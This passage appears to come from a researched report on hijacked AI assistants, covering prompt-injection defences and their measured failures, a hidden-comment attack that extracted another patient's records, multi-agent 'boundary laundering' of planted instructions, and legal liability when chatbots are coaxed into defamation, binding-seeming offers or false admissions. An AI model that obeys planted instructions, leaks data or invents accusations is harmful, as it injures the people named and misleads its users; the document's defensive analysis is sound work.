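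Suppose Marta asks her agent to compare three heaters and email her the result. The planning model writes a program that opens three pages, has the quarantined model extract the safety details, compares them, and sends one email to Marta. The white paragraph can't add a second email to someone else, because the planning model finished writing the program before any page was opened.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was built to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cautions that these results come from fixed attacks, and it reports an adaptive test of a related system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut attack success from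 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and attacks rewritten to get around it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. The researchers, who build agent-security tools, used a single handwritten attack template and acknowledge that it may have been weak.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to build a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill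 and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The parents in Marta's group chat made a similar mistake when they took a seller's claim for independent advice.

One defence is to pass outside text between agents through a separate channel. In benchmark tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0 percent with the separate channel. The agents finished fewer tasks as a result, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

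### A false sentence in a permitted answer

The planned email still goes to Marta, and its contents depend on the quarantined model's output after processing the white paragraph. If that output lists the recalled heater as having the best safety record, the email is false but still passes every check. CaMeL's developers say they don't aim to prevent this. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* adds that this undefended channel grows as agents produce more text that people act on. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents that operate a computer by clicking. Planted material can't add a step to the plan, but it can influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes.

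Software that tracked the source of each sentence would help. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models paraphrase and combine what they read, so source labels can get lost. Operators could instead label everything derived from outside text as untrusted, but then nearly every answer based on a web search would have the same label, and readers wouldn't know which sentence to doubt.

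A fixed plan could still protect the content of some answers. The planning model could include a step that looks up each of Marta's three heaters in the regulator's recall list and has ordinary software print the result. The company's white paragraph was meant to make the assistant leave out the recall, but it couldn't do that if no model that had read the page handled the lookup or the printing. This works only for facts that someone trustworthy keeps in a list, and only if the planning model includes the step. None of these studies tested it.

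### Limiting what an agent can read and send

Operators can also limit an agent's permissions, but ordinary code has to enforce the limits. The security company Quarkslab showed why with a mock medical assistant built on Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024. The system prompt limited access to the logged-in patient's records, and the assistant refused a direct request for another patient's. A hidden comment in a file sent to the assistant got the records anyway. The attack stopped working once the function that fetches records checked that the requested patient was the one logged in.

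The same approach suits a bot that posts in public. If the code that publishes Grok's replies had refused to post links under promoted posts, it would have stopped the "Grokking" scam regardless of what anyone asked Grok.

Nassi and colleagues propose several limits for assistants like Gemini. Each agent's context would stay separate, only the main model could launch agents, and an agent would need the user's confirmation to use a second tool in the same step. They also suggest running a request twice, with and without the outside material, and asking the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. This could catch an unwanted action, but Marta wants the web pages to change her answer, so a difference wouldn't be a sign of an attack. The method may be fragile even for actions. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that also compares two runs, and succeeded 76 percent of the time without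 using knowledge of how it worked and 95 percent of the time when they used that knowledge.

### Leaving out pages that strangers can edit

The operator must be more selective about sources to stop false reviews. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov reran their 176 questions on the research agent Co-STORM with eight sites blocked, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Comments planted on those sites could no longer reach the agent. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A grading model gave the reports 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.30 without the block.

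The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the loss they measured is tiny. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and can miss what first-hand accounts contribute. That is plausible for a question like how to cancel an internet contract, but human readers would have to confirm it. The bigger problem may be that the list covers only eight sites. Scammers put some of their fake airline numbers in Yelp reviews and on hacked government and university websites, which the list leaves out, as it would a small parents' forum.

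A model could also screen the text of every page the agent retrieves. This would add 33 to 61 percent to the number of model calls, or 7 to 11 percent if it screened only pages from user-written sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov calculated this increase but didn't measure how many planted texts the screening would catch, so their claim that no defence stopped the attack without harming the reports is untested for screening.

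Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text, work against the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. In tests, however, the planted recommendations were smoother than real forum posts, so a filter for odd text would have discarded the real posts and kept the planted ones. A filter for smooth text would also do poorly. Given one planted and one honest extract, the best of the three measures tested would identify the planted one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

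Checking the finished report didn't work either. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Co-STORM's manipulated reports scored 0.857 against the clean report on the same question, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.723 against each other. Using a second clean report on the same question would have been a fairer comparison, but would probably have given much the same result, since the attack changes so little of the text. In practice, a defender wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

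### Showing whose words they are

Some planted material will get through, so it helps to label outside content in the assistant's answer. In Permiso's demonstration, a box marked with the web page's address would have shown that the fake account alert came from the page, not the assistant. Labelling is easy when the software copies a link or an image straight from a page. It is much harder when the model has rewritten the page in its own words, because the software can't identify which phrases to put in the box.

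Ordinary code can easily find and disable links and buttons. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such code can withstand attack. In its tests, an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. In separate tests with default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

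A filter for secrets searches for specific patterns in text. Code can search for links and for phone numbers like the one in the Gmail demonstration in much the same way. An operator could also replace any airline's number with the one on the airline's own website. But this kind of filter can't identify a false claim about a heater, because the claim has no comparable pattern to search for.

### Approval before an official account posts

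A person who read each post before publication could have stopped the remorseful Grok apology if they also saw the request for it. This kind of review is practical for a company's announcements but not for a bot like Grok. If Grok replied to one in ten of its 1.27 million daily mentions and each reply took 30 seconds to check, X would need more than 1,000 hours of checking a day. People who approve things constantly also tend to stop looking closely. X could more easily post company statements from a separate account, so that nobody expects them from @grok.

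Automated approval is faster, but its quality varies widely. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested it on 900 AI-written answers in which human readers had marked any claim that the source material didn't support. The checker from a publishing system called Lightcap, running on the model Ministral 14B, approved 291 of the 302 answers with unsupported claims. Of the answers it approved, 33.8 percent contained such a claim, about the same share as in the full set. A simpler prompt, which asked the same model only whether the source supported every factual statement, approved only 41 of the 302, but it also held back about a third of the answers without unsupported claims.

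Either checker would be right to approve the claim about the heater, because the company's page does support it. These checks can catch claims the assistant made up, but they rely on the source being honest.

Alpay and Alpay also examined tying each approval to the exact text with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character. This stops an attacker from getting a harmless draft approved and then having the system publish a different one. When the researchers planted text meant to make a model add a sentence to answers it was rewriting, none of the 266 valid rewrites contained that sentence. But they used only two fixed attack texts, so this is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

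### Reach and retractions

In their study of altered images, Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit the reach of what assistants post, flag it as possibly manipulated, or help spread retractions. They didn't test any of these measures.

Limiting reach would have helped against Grokking, where the attackers had paid for an audience. It would have helped less with the Grok apology, which reached most people through the news. General warnings seem unpromising because the AI labels had little effect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. A warning on every answer would also cast doubt on the true ones.

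Retractions are better supported by evidence, since Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of a misleading AI. But it is hard to reach the people who saw the original. An operator that records which pages each answer relied on could send a correction to everyone whose answer drew on the heater company's page. It would have to keep those records for months, which would reduce users' privacy. Marta would get the correction, but the parents in her group chat would see it only if she passed it on.

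### Altered images

Hardly any of these defences help when the model misperceives a picture. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image models resist small alterations, but Zhang and colleagues report that the proposed defences were either quickly broken or limited to a narrow set of attacks. Even if a model resisted 95 percent of altered images, an attacker could test different versions in private until one worked.

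They suggest that assistants spell out their reasoning so that users can spot a mismatch. This would help the user more than the model, since Nie and colleagues found that thinking longer didn't reliably protect models from such images. If an assistant starts by saying that it sees a box of the pregnancy supplement Natalben, anyone looking at a box of Roaccutane will know something is wrong. An attacker who writes the question can ask for a one-word answer, so the operator would need to require the description in the system message, where instruction ranking gives it some protection. The description also doesn't help users who can't identify the object themselves, such as someone who can't tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom.

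Zhang and colleagues also mention cryptographic checks that tie a photo to the camera that took it, which could reveal later changes without relying on the model's perception.

The table summarises what each defence does against the four routes when the attacker wants a false or misleading statement.

| Defence | Prompt | Planted text | Poisoned sources | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | Only if the operator has set a rule | Reduces it | No effect | Protects a required description |
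| Marking outside text | No effect | Weak against adaptive attackers | No effect | No effect |
| Injection filters | Little effect | Stop copied phrases | No effect | No effect |
| CaMeL and similar designs | No effect | Stop unplanned actions, not false answers | No effect on false answers | No effect on false answers |
| Limits on what an agent can send | Stop banned links and recipients | Stop banned links and recipients | Stop banned links and recipients | Little effect |
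| Dropping user-written pages | No effect | Stops it on blocked sites | Stops it on blocked sites | Removes pictures from blocked sites only |
| Marking quotations, disabling links | Stops live links | Stops live links, exposes copied text | Stops live links, exposes copied text | Little effect |
| Human approval before posting | Works if the reviewer sees the request | Works if the reviewer spots the planted text | Works if the reviewer checks the claim | Works if the reviewer compares picture and answer |
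| Describing the picture first | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works if the reader can see the mismatch |
| Retraction | After the fact | After the fact | After the fact | After the fact |

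## Who answers for the words

Suppose an insurance company runs an assistant that answers questions through the company's public social media account, using a model rented from a developer. A stranger gets the assistant to post a message falsely accusing Daniel, a roofer, of stealing his customers' deposits and giving his full name. A local news site repeats the accusation, and within a month four of Daniel's customers cancel.

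Daniel could sue the stranger, the insurer, the developer, the social network or the news site, and his main claim would be defamation. In most US states he would have to show a false statement of fact about him, publication, fault and usually harm. Publication means only that the statement reached someone besides Daniel. A private person can generally prove fault by showing that the defendant was careless. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

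Courts have begun to rule on false statements by chatbots, but none of the rulings below concerns an assistant hijacked by an outsider, so applying them to Daniel's case means extending the law by analogy. Google has suggested manipulation in one pending case. The outcome for Daniel may also depend on whether the stranger dictated the accusation, asked a question that assumed it, or planted it on a page that the assistant would read.

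### The stranger

The stranger is unlikely to escape responsibility by arguing that he only typed words into a machine and that the insurer published them. American courts generally treat someone who deliberately brings about a publication as a publisher, and the originator of a libel is also liable for repetitions that he intended or should have expected. German law has a similar rule. Under LG München I (2026), a judgment of a regional court in Munich, anyone who willingly contributes to a violation is among those responsible for it, even if they contribute by exploiting what somebody else does.

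Inducing the statement also helps to prove the stranger's fault. If he invented the theft and dictated it to the assistant, he knew it was false. Fault is harder to prove if he asked a leading question, because he can say that he had heard a rumour and wanted to check it. But if he asked in public why Daniel kept his customers' deposits, the question is itself an accusation, and Daniel can sue over it whatever the assistant replied. Daniel can also sue over a planted page. In either case, the assistant's reply matters mainly for damages, since it may have reached or convinced more people.

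The stranger could also argue that he didn't cause the post, since the assistant refused nineteen times before posting the accusation on the twentieth. That argument is weak because he kept trying until it worked. His real protection is that he may be anonymous, abroad or broke, so Daniel will probably pursue the insurer instead.

### Whether the insurer made the statement

The insurer may reply that its assistant, not the company, made the statement. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a customer, Moffatt, about fares for a trip to his grandmother's funeral. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, thought the airline was in effect describing its chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt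 v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the ruling found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot gave him untrue or misleading information, that the airline was negligent, and that he lost money by relying on the information. He received $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The part about responsibility for the chatbot also applies to Daniel's case, but the rest doesn't, because Moffatt was a customer who believed what the chatbot told him, while Daniel never consulted the insurer's assistant and lost business because other people believed it.

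The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, went into more detail in May 2026. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* describes the case, in which a beauty clinic's chatbot told visitors that the clinic's two managing directors were specialist doctors. They were doctors, but had no specialist qualification. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the material it drew on did not contain the claim. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to talk to customers and could sufficiently control. It noted that the clinic had shown this control after a complaint, when it stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. The court applied the law on misleading advertising. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale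 Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The ruling closest to Daniel's case concerns Grok. On August 6, 2025, the @grok account answered a user on X with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state money, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any. In September, Hamburg's regional court ordered the company behind the account to stop making the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that the company had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on its account. It also reasoned that users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts, and it rejected the idea that people discount what an AI posts.

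On that reasoning, people's trust in what an assistant says, which makes it worth hijacking, is also a reason to hold its operator responsible. But the order is a weak precedent, because the court issued it without a hearing and gave only about a page of reasons, and the company had offered nothing to support the claim about Campact. The court also didn't discuss in the order whether the user had steered Grok towards its answer.

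### When the assistant only passes something on

The Munich judgment, from May 28, 2026, has much fuller reasoning. When people typed a publishing house's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, they saw an AI Overview, the summary Google displays above its search results, stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for such a violation, and that courts had long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible, which means they have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation.

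The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. It summarized and judged the search results in its own words, gave advice, and connected the publisher with other firms in ways none of the linked pages did. The first source listed didn't mention the publisher. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The publisher didn't have to prove fault to get an order stopping the claims. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal and described the errors as narrow.

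Four days later, a Berlin court reached the opposite result on different facts. A perfume distributor objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other websites' content. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) suggests the two rulings may be compatible, because the perfume answers largely stayed within the search results, while the overview about the publisher went beyond them.

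The difference could matter to Daniel. If the stranger planted a story about stolen deposits and the assistant repeated it with a link, the insurer would say it only passed on someone else's claim, as in Berlin. If the assistant added that customers should avoid Daniel, the case would look more like Munich. Berlin is probably a weak guide, though, because trademark liability depends on whether a company used a name in its own commercial communication, not on who defamed someone. Daniel's neighbours also read the post on an insurer's account, where they weren't expecting search results.

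Another part of the Munich court's reasoning is weaker when an agent is hijacked. The court worried that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the websites behind the overview had never made the accusation. Daniel can, at least in theory, sue someone other than the insurer. The insurer could also argue that the court attributed the overview to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, whereas here a stranger influenced the answer too. Daniel's best reply is that the insurer decided how much influence strangers would have.

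### Belief, fault and harm in the American cases

In the US, Daniel would have to address *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely said it accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI before trial. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Covington, 2025) emphasizes that the court asked what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have concluded. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that such a reader would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings.

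Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters also failed to show that the journalist believed the summary. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, adds that Walters couldn't recover damages or prove even negligence.

Daniel's case is stronger in most of these respects. The journalist was one reader, working on a story about the lawsuit that ChatGPT misdescribed. Daniel's neighbours saw a public post, probably without any warning beside it, and had no document to compare it with. His case could still suffer if the request that prompted the post was visible, because a reader who saw the request may take the post for a prank. The same post may still defame him to someone who sees only a screenshot of the reply.

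A Delaware judge declined to follow *Walters* at an early stage of a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck had already sued Meta over AI-generated statements, and that case settled in August 2025 (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). His complaint against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. On July 24, 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) notes that the ruling could leave Google liable for the chatbot's alleged statements, but the judge decided only that Starbuck may try to prove his case. At this stage, Delaware requires only that success be possible, not probable.

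Two points from the opinion would help Daniel. In Delaware, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the accusation, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. And the judge wouldn't let Google rely on its warnings without evidence of what users had seen.

Starbuck's argument about fault rests largely on notice. Google's legal department received two letters from him, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. He is treated as a public figure for now, so he will have to show that the people responsible for the output knew or suspected it was false. Daniel would have an easier task because he only has to show carelessness. He could point out that security researchers have described these attacks since 2022, and ask why an insurer let its assistant publicly discuss crimes by named people. The insurer would reply that it took reasonable precautions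 and a determined attacker got past them. If true, that is a good defence to a negligence claim, at least until someone tells the insurer about the post and it leaves the post up.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* comes closest to Daniel's kind of loss. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that in late 2024, customers cancelled contracts with the company and told it they had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it. Few plaintiffs have customers who will say which sentence made them leave. A letter that came with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

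Google tried to move the case to federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge found that it had asked too late and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The ruling did not decide who is liable. Daniel would need similar evidence from his four customers and would have to separate the harm done by the insurer's post from the harm done by the news site.

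### The company that built the model

Google, OpenAI and the company behind Grok all deployed their own models, so none of these cases shows what happens when the developer and the operator are different companies. The insurer's developer supplied a model that can follow a stranger's instructions, but it didn't decide to connect it to a public account. Daniel would have to show that the developer was careless in building or testing the model, or in describing its limits to the insurer, and that this carelessness led to the post.

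The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body that publishes statements on unsettled legal questions, has concluded that in England and Wales, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that the taskforce's statement isn't law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones. The statement also deals with unintended harm, whereas the stranger intended this harm. Still, foreseeability seems the right question. The developer could certainly have predicted that strangers would try to make the model lie about someone, even though it couldn't have predicted a lie about Daniel.

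The taskforce gives more weight to the operator's role. According to Freshfields' summary, a company is more likely to be liable for a chatbot's statement when it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, adopts the output, or publishes it without adequate oversight. An assistant on the insurer's account fits that description well. Daniel would also need evidence that the statement caused serious harm to sue for defamation in England, a requirement explained in CMS's *UKJT consultation*. His four cancellations would be part of that evidence.

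California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The insurer can therefore argue that the attacker who hijacked its assistant was at fault.

The European Union dropped its plan for a separate AI Liability Directive, as Ashurst notes, but its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a third party also contributed to the damage, which could matter a great deal after a hijacking, where the attacker would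 be that third party.

It probably won't help Daniel, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, privacy violations, discrimination, or harm to property used only for work or to data used for work. Damage to reputation isn't on the list. Daniel might have a claim if the accusation made him clinically depressed, but the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so he would have to argue that the defect lay in the software and not merely in what it wrote about him. Marta would have to make the same argument if the recalled heater burned down her house, although the directive does cover that kind of damage.

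### The social network

In the US, Daniel has little chance of winning a lawsuit against the social network. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. For the network, the assistant's post is information provided by the insurer. European law protects platforms less and generally requires them to act once they know about unlawful content. Daniel should therefore report the post to the network immediately, with evidence that the accusation is false.

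Whether an attacker induced the assistant to write the post affects the network's position only if the network did more than host it. A network does more than pass on what others provided if it operates the assistant itself or recommends the accusation in words its own AI wrote.

It is less clear whether the insurer could use Section 230. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it gives no protection for AI-generated content. The usual reason is that the law protects companies only for information that others create, and a company whose system composes a false sentence has helped to create that sentence. Google's motion in the Starbuck case relied on arguments about damages, publication and actual malice, so the Delaware court didn't rule on Section 230.

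A hijacking gives the insurer a better argument than Google would have had. If the assistant posted a stranger's sentence unchanged, whether the stranger dictated it or planted it on a page, the insurer can say that the stranger provided the information. But the statute also treats anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing content as a provider. If the assistant supplied details of a theft in answer to a leading question, the insurer's system wrote some of the libel. This would give operators an odd incentive to prefer assistants that repeat strangers' words exactly over ones that rephrase them.

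### The news site

The news site can't avoid liability by attributing the accusation to the insurer's assistant. In US and English law, someone who repeats a libel is ordinarily responsible for it much as if they had made it first, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. Section 230 would probably protect a reader who merely shared the insurer's post, but it doesn't protect an article that the site's own staff wrote.

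In the US, Daniel would still have to show that the site was at fault. A reporter who had called him or checked for theft charges would have found no sign of a theft. The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters would work against the reporter, because printing a chatbot's accusation unchecked is more careless when more people know that chatbots invent them.

The site is in a worse position if its reporter saw the stranger's request and left it out, as many outlets did when they reported Grok's apology. But the site could safely report that a stranger had tricked an insurer's assistant into making a false accusation, provided it made clear that the accusation was false. It might not need to name Daniel.

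### Coaxed apologies and offers

Suppose a friend of Daniel's now asks the assistant to apologize and offer him $50,000, and it does. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dealt with a similar case in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he showed it the evidence, it promised compensation and suggested that he sue in that court. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* puts the promise at 100,000 yuan. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost.

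The court ruled that an AI is not a legal person and can't make a binding promise itself, and that the developer had not authorized the chatbot to make one for the company. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the court also required proof of fault and actual harm, which Liang couldn't supply. Neither side appealed. On this reasoning, the user who said DeepSeek's chatbot had promised him 3,000 yuan would have no right to the money either.

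Other legal systems would probably reject a coaxed offer for a simpler reason. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have thought the company meant the offer. Chris Bakke couldn't reasonably have thought the dealer meant to sell him a Chevrolet for one dollar, because he had told the chatbot to agree with everything. The same applies to Daniel's friend, who knows where the $50,000 offer came from, and to Daniel if he has read the thread.

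An assistant's offers can sometimes bind the company that uses it. If the insurer uses the assistant to settle claims, and Daniel asks an ordinary question about his own policy and gets an ordinary-looking offer, a court could well treat it as the insurer's offer. Moffatt didn't enforce a promise by Air Canada, but he recovered money because he had asked in good faith and relied on the answer. Someone who wrote the assistant's answer themselves couldn't claim to have relied on it.

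Daniel could also offer an apology as evidence that the insurer was at fault, even if the apology promised him nothing. Similarly, Starbuck's complaint alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google asked the court to assume that manipulative prompts had produced the admission about bias. The judge refused to do so before the parties had exchanged evidence, and left open whether an AI can understand its own design and report on it accurately.

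This seems to give the chatbot's admission too much weight. A chatbot doesn't normally have a record of what it told millions of other people, and a model that invents a criminal conviction can just as easily invent a number or a confession. The judge applied a rule that favours plaintiffs at this stage, and said the admission could be examined again later. But the ruling shows that a coaxed admission can help get a lawsuit past this stage even if it is worthless as proof, and the company then has to hand over documents and pay lawyers for months.

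### How much to ask of operators

The best argument for making the insurer pay is that it can prevent the harm more easily than anyone else except the stranger. The clinic in the Hamm case fixed its chatbot with an instruction and a keyword filter. An insurer's assistant doesn't need to discuss theft by local roofers, so the insurer could block the whole subject. The insurer also benefits from the assistant. Unlike the stranger, it can be found and can pay damages, so if Daniel can't recover from it, he may not recover from anyone.

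The objection to liability without fault is that people could create claims whenever they liked. Even an assistant that resists 99 percent of attempts to make it accuse someone will probably produce the accusation for a person who tries a few hundred times. A competitor could do this to the insurer, and so could a friend of Daniel's who hoped to share the damages. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hold back innovation. Google made a related argument in Munich, but the court there noted that Google had offered no evidence that liability would make AI in search impossible.

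Existing rules deal with some of the abuse. A plaintiff who arranges his own defamation has generally consented to it, and a statement that only he saw hasn't been published to anyone else. Google may raise both points against Starbuck, since the judge acknowledged that it was unclear who had received the 22 statements. These rules don't help when the person who coaxed the assistant has no visible connection to the plaintiff. To find the connection, the insurer would need records of who asked the assistant for what.

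German law suggests one approach, in which a court can order someone to stop without finding them at fault, but damages generally require fault. Daniel could then get the post taken down even if the insurer had done everything right, but could get money only if it had been careless. That seems fair to both of them. The Munich court also considered a further limit, a duty to check a statement only after somebody complains. It didn't have to decide, because the publisher had complained and Google still hadn't checked the overview against its sources.

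An attacker who knew about an order to stop could try to make the assistant repeat the accusation and so put its operator in breach. The orders in Hamburg and Munich threaten up to €250,000 for each breach, and switching off one answer doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce it again. The Hamm order threatens fines only for breaches that are the operator's fault, so a clinic that kept its filter running would have a defence. A filter on Daniel's name would cost the insurer little. The operator of a general assistant like Grok would need one for every person who had won an order, and each filter would also block some true answers about people with the same name.

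## What signatures, labels and agent identities can prove

If the insurer denied that its assistant had accused Daniel of theft, a digital signature could settle that part of the dispute. The operator would keep a secret number, called a private key, and its software would use the key to compute a signature for every answer. Anyone could then check an answer against a matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed even one word of the answer or invented all of it. The accusation against Daniel would pass because the assistant did write it, but Daniel's customers would learn nothing from the check about the stranger who got the assistant to write it.

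Signatures could make a hijacked answer more convincing. Suppose 1,000 answers are circulating under an assistant's name. Of these, 900 are genuine and true, 90 are false ones made with an image editor, and 10 are false ones the assistant wrote after attackers hijacked it. If readers can't tell them apart, 10 percent of the answers they might trust are false. Once the operator signs its answers, readers can discard the 90 fakes, and only 10 of the remaining 910, or 1.1 percent, are false. Readers are better off, and they are right to trust signed answers more than they trusted unsigned ones. But the 10 hijacked answers gain that trust too, and people who used to fake screenshots now have a reason to learn hijacking.

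### Email from the right server

Email systems have checked senders' domains for years. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. DMARC requires at least one of those checks to match the domain that readers see in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask other mail systems to reject messages that fail. Together, these methods make it hard for a stranger to send mail from the bank's exact domain.

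The three email checks show which domain takes responsibility for a message, but not who wanted it sent, so they don't help when a bank's own server sends a stranger's message. A message like the phishing email that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire got out of a company's support bot would normally pass all three.

But email authentication could have helped one step earlier, when the researchers forged a customer's address to write to the bot. If the company had run the same checks on incoming mail and kept failed messages away from the bot, the bot wouldn't have mistaken the researchers for the customer.

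### What a C2PA credential attests

For pictures, video and documents, the best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its provenance records are called Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes their parts, which work as follows when, say, an image generator makes a picture of a heater:

1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Two are compulsory. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to the file with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
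2. The software puts together a claim, which connects the assertions to whoever is signing.
3. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate from an outside authority identifies the key's holder.
4. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

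If every check passes, the viewer knows that the file hasn't changed since signing and that a signer on the trust list vouched for the statements. The statements may still be wrong, and C2PA explains that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

A credential on a source can be more useful than one on the answer. If a camera signed the heater company's product photo, and the company then altered the colours to mislead a model, the hash would no longer match. But the company can remove the credential, and its photo will look like the many others that never had one. In C2PA's FAQ, the answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe." A signature on the assistant's answer wouldn't help, because in the attacks by Zhang and colleagues the model is genuine and its answer matches what it perceives, so every statement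 in the answer's credential could be accurate.

### Credentials in plain text

Most of the hijacked statements in earlier sections were text, which is harder to attach a record to. Encypher, a company that sells signing services, wrote the C2PA standard's text specification. Its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4 of the standard. A web page can contain the credential or link to it. Source code and similar files can hold it in a comment. For plain text, software turns the credential into invisible characters and adds them at the end, so they stay with the text when somebody copies and pastes it.

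The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character. C2PA uses 256 characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, according to *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a note for Unicode's technical committee. Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules for those characters, but they think it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display.

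A credential embedded in a hijacked answer as invisible text can be lost or broken before anyone checks it. Attackers can also hide instructions in invisible text, so an assistant that strips it out as a precaution will remove credentials too. The credential sits at the end of the answer, so copying one sentence leaves it behind. Correcting a typo in a full copy breaks the hash, and a screenshot keeps none of the characters. Marta pasted a whole answer into the parents' group chat, so a credential might have survived, but the other parents would have needed an app that could read it.

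### A camera that signed an AI picture

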